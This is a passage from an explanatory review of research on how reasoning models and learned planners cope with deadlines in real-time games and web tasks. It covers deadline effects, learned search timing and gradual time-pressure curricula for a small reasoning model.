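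Most of the other failures, such as clicking in the wrong place or misunderstanding the task, had less to do with timing, though 21% were attempts that ran out of time or stopped early. Thinking less doesn't solve the whole problem. The three models with fixed reasoning effort almost never failed by thinking too long, but 26% of their failures came from acting or waiting at the wrong moment.

These labels describe what the models did. Tang and colleagues say they "do not verify internal cognitive mechanisms", so a model that waited at the wrong moment may have predicted the danger and ignored it, or may never have looked ahead. The judge was also one of the models tested.

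The researchers gave the same tasks to 27 people. In the games, people succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 31.7% for the best model. People acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the models took 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. On the web tasks, people succeeded 7.3% of the time, compared with 52.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Tang and colleagues suggest that people needed longer to make sense of unfamiliar rules. Those who act fastest therefore don't always do best under a deadline, since some tasks also require a lot of reading.

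### Which thinking a deadline removes

When each step of thinking carries a penalty, a network should give up the least useful thinking first. A deadline can instead remove the most useful thinking, because it cuts off the longest thinking, and a network may think longest when thinking helps most.

Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, found this pattern when they asked Claude Haiku 5.5 to accept or reject simulated laboratory samples. Accepting a good sample earned a point, accepting a bad one lost a point, and rejecting either kind scored almost nothing. If an answer came late, the system rejected the sample.

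Researchers collected answers under a 60-second deadline, then calculated what would have happened under a 2.1-second deadline. On average, answers that would have met the shorter deadline were worth about 0.05 points more than rejecting, and those that would have missed it were worth about 0.25 points more. Answers with more than 400 thinking tokens were worth 0.53 points more, and none of them would have met the shorter deadline.

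The model had no reason to hurry when it wrote those answers. In a separate test, the prompt stated the true deadline, but a 2.1-second limit still nearly eliminated the advantage of thinking over answering directly. Stating a deadline in the prompt may not be enough if the model has never been trained with one.

### Learning when to search

Muppidi and colleagues trained a small network to choose how long to run a tree search like AlphaZero's in games that continue during the search. The network could choose one to four frames. Meanwhile, the reflex policy kept choosing moves. The search took those moves into account, so it planned from the position the game would be in when the search finished.

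The small network learned from the game's rewards alone. It scored 10% higher than the best fixed search time in Pac-Man, 11% higher in Snake and 65% higher in Tetris. The search did the same average amount of work per frame whatever its length, so these gains came from better timing.

In Pac-Man, the network searched longer when it was safe, using the shortest search when a ghost was close and the longest when the nearest ghost was far away. But in Tetris, it used the shortest search almost only on nearly empty boards and searched longer on crowded ones. In Snake, it searched longer when the snake had few safe moves. How long a network should search depends on both the danger of waiting and the danger of a careless move, and the danger of a careless move seems to have mattered more in Tetris and Snake.

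As in the maze experiment, the designers supplied the search, so the results don't show whether a network would develop one under time pressure.

### Raising the pressure gradually

Schneider and colleagues trained the language model itself. They used reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, in versions of Frogger and Snake. In Frogger, a frog crosses a road, and the three training tasks included crossing sideways and visiting checkpoints in order. The Snake training tasks varied what the snake had to eat and avoid. The researchers kept one task per game out of training. In Frogger, the frog had to cross the road and return to its starting square, and in Snake, the snake had to eat five numbered items in order.

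The reward depended only on how much of the task the model completed, with no deduction for thinking. Unlike the length penalties used to shorten reasoning, this reward let the model learn when a delay mattered.

The researchers made three changes to ordinary training:

- The game kept moving while the model reasoned during training.
- Each new state of the game appeared in the middle of the model's reasoning. Otherwise, the model might plan around a car that had already moved.
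- The update interval started at 1,600 tokens and shrank every 40 training steps, reaching its final length after 640.

For a final interval of 50 tokens, each cut shortened the interval by about a fifth. It fell from 1,600 tokens to 1,288, then 1,037, and reached 283 halfway through training.

They added these changes one at a time in Snake. The scores show the average share of the reward that the model earned, at intervals of 200, 100 and 50 tokens:

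| Training | Training tasks: 200 | 100 | 50 | New task: 200 | 100 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a game that waits | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| + game keeps moving | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| + new states arrive mid-thought | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| + pressure rises gradually | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Training in a moving game had the largest effect, 48 percentage points on average. Seeing new states while thinking helped mainly at 200 tokens, possibly because models trained at 50 or 100 tokens from the start had learned to think so briefly that few new states arrived before they acted. Increasing the time pressure gradually made up most of the difference on the training tasks. It helped much less on the new task at 50 tokens, where the score rose from 0.57 to 0.60.

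The researchers compared their full method with several others in both games. One model trained with budget forcing, so it had to act at every update, and another trained to choose moves without any written reasoning. They also built a version of AgileThinker from the model that had trained in games that wait. The table shows how much of its reward each agent lost when the interval fell from 400 tokens to 50:

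| Agent | Training tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in games that wait | at least 97% | at least 97% |
| AgileThinker | 60% | 52% |
| Budget forcing | 43% | 54% |
| Schneider and colleagues' method | 18% | 31% |

The comparison puts AgileThinker at a disadvantage because Wen and colleagues designed it for much larger models and for intervals at least ten times longer. Schneider's method also benefited from a training schedule that ended at the interval used in the test. But budget forcing also had a limit matched to that interval, and it still lost more than Schneider's method.

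### A cap or a choice

Budget forcing imposes a fixed cap, so at a 50-token interval the model could never think for more than 50 tokens before a move. Schneider's agent could think for 200 tokens, but it would miss three turns because the environment kept moving.

This changed how the agents failed on the new Frogger task. At 50 tokens, the model with budget forcing lost 76% of its games through wrong moves and none by failing to act in time. Schneider's agent lost 12% through wrong moves and 19% by failing to act in time, and won the other 69%. The model trained in games that wait made no wrong moves, but it lost every game because a car hit it while it was still thinking.

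With budget forcing, the model won 97% of its Frogger games at 400 tokens, slightly more than Schneider's agent, but only 28% at 200 tokens. A cap does little harm until it is shorter than the reasoning the task requires. Below that length, it affects every difficult decision, even when the frog could safely have waited.

Schneider and colleagues conclude that their agent learned to think longer when a delay was safe. They infer this from its low rates of both kinds of error, but an agent could also achieve those rates by learning to reason more concisely everywhere. Muppidi and colleagues had stronger evidence because they compared search times with the danger in each position.

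### Why starting under high pressure fails

In Snake, an agent trained at a constant interval of 50 tokens scored 0.60 on the training tasks, while one that started with longer intervals and worked down to 50 scored 0.85. The two agents had the same design, number of training steps and final time limit. Training under that limit from the start therefore produced worse play than the limit allowed.

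Schneider and colleagues think that a model trained under constant high time pressure learns fragile tricks, whereas one that starts with more time can first work out how to play. Reinforcement learning makes this plausible. A beginner may need several hundred tokens to find a safe route. At 50 tokens per update, it will often lose before it finishes, so training rarely rewards thinking and pushes the model toward quick guesses. Once it stops thinking, it has few examples of successful reasoning to improve on. At 1,600 tokens per update, it can finish, learn which parts of its reasoning matter, and then gradually shorten them.

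The Frogger training records fit this explanation. At the start of training, wrong moves ended 60% of games for the model with budget forcing and 40% for the two models that had time to think. By the end, the figure fell only to 50% with budget forcing but almost to zero for the other two models. The gradual schedule probably also let the model write more during training, so some of its advantage could come from extra practice at reasoning.

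The maze networks at first gained nothing from imagining routes, and the small transformer similarly needed written steps to learn longer star-graph plans. A severe time limit early in training may therefore prevent a network from learning a kind of planning that would later have been fast enough.

### What happens inside the network

The agent trained without written reasoning was the closest to a pure reflex policy. The length of the interval hardly affected it, but it earned little reward, and its reward fell by 28% on new tasks, compared with at most 10% for the methods that used reasoning. Even at 50 tokens, the two methods that had learned to reason under time pressure did at least as well as this agent in every comparison.

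This suggests that the agent had learned responses specific to its training tasks. It may still have looked ahead, because a forward pass can contain some look-ahead, as the chess networks show. But any internal planning was much less effective than even a few dozen written tokens.

It's harder to say what Schneider's main agent was doing by the end of training. Fifty tokens is about two sentences, enough to note where a car will be next and decide to wait. The agent may have kept writing out its look-ahead and cut everything else. It may also have moved some of the look-ahead steps into the forward pass, or replaced them with rules of thumb that work on most roads. Any of these changes would shorten its written reasoning and could produce the same moves.

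Schneider and colleagues did not examine activations to tell these possibilities apart, nor did the other researchers who tested language models in moving games. Probes could test whether the activations contain more information about the frog's later moves, before the model has written anything, as the interval shrinks. Causal interventions could test whether the model uses that information. Replacing the model's written reasoning with filler would show how much the model still depends on what it writes.

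Schneider and colleagues could also extend their schedule until the agent had no room for written reasoning. If it then played better than the agent that never had room for it, it would have learned something from the slow start that it could carry out within the forward pass. The result might differ for larger models, which can do more reasoning without writing it down, and outside simulations, where developers can't slow the world down while a model learns.
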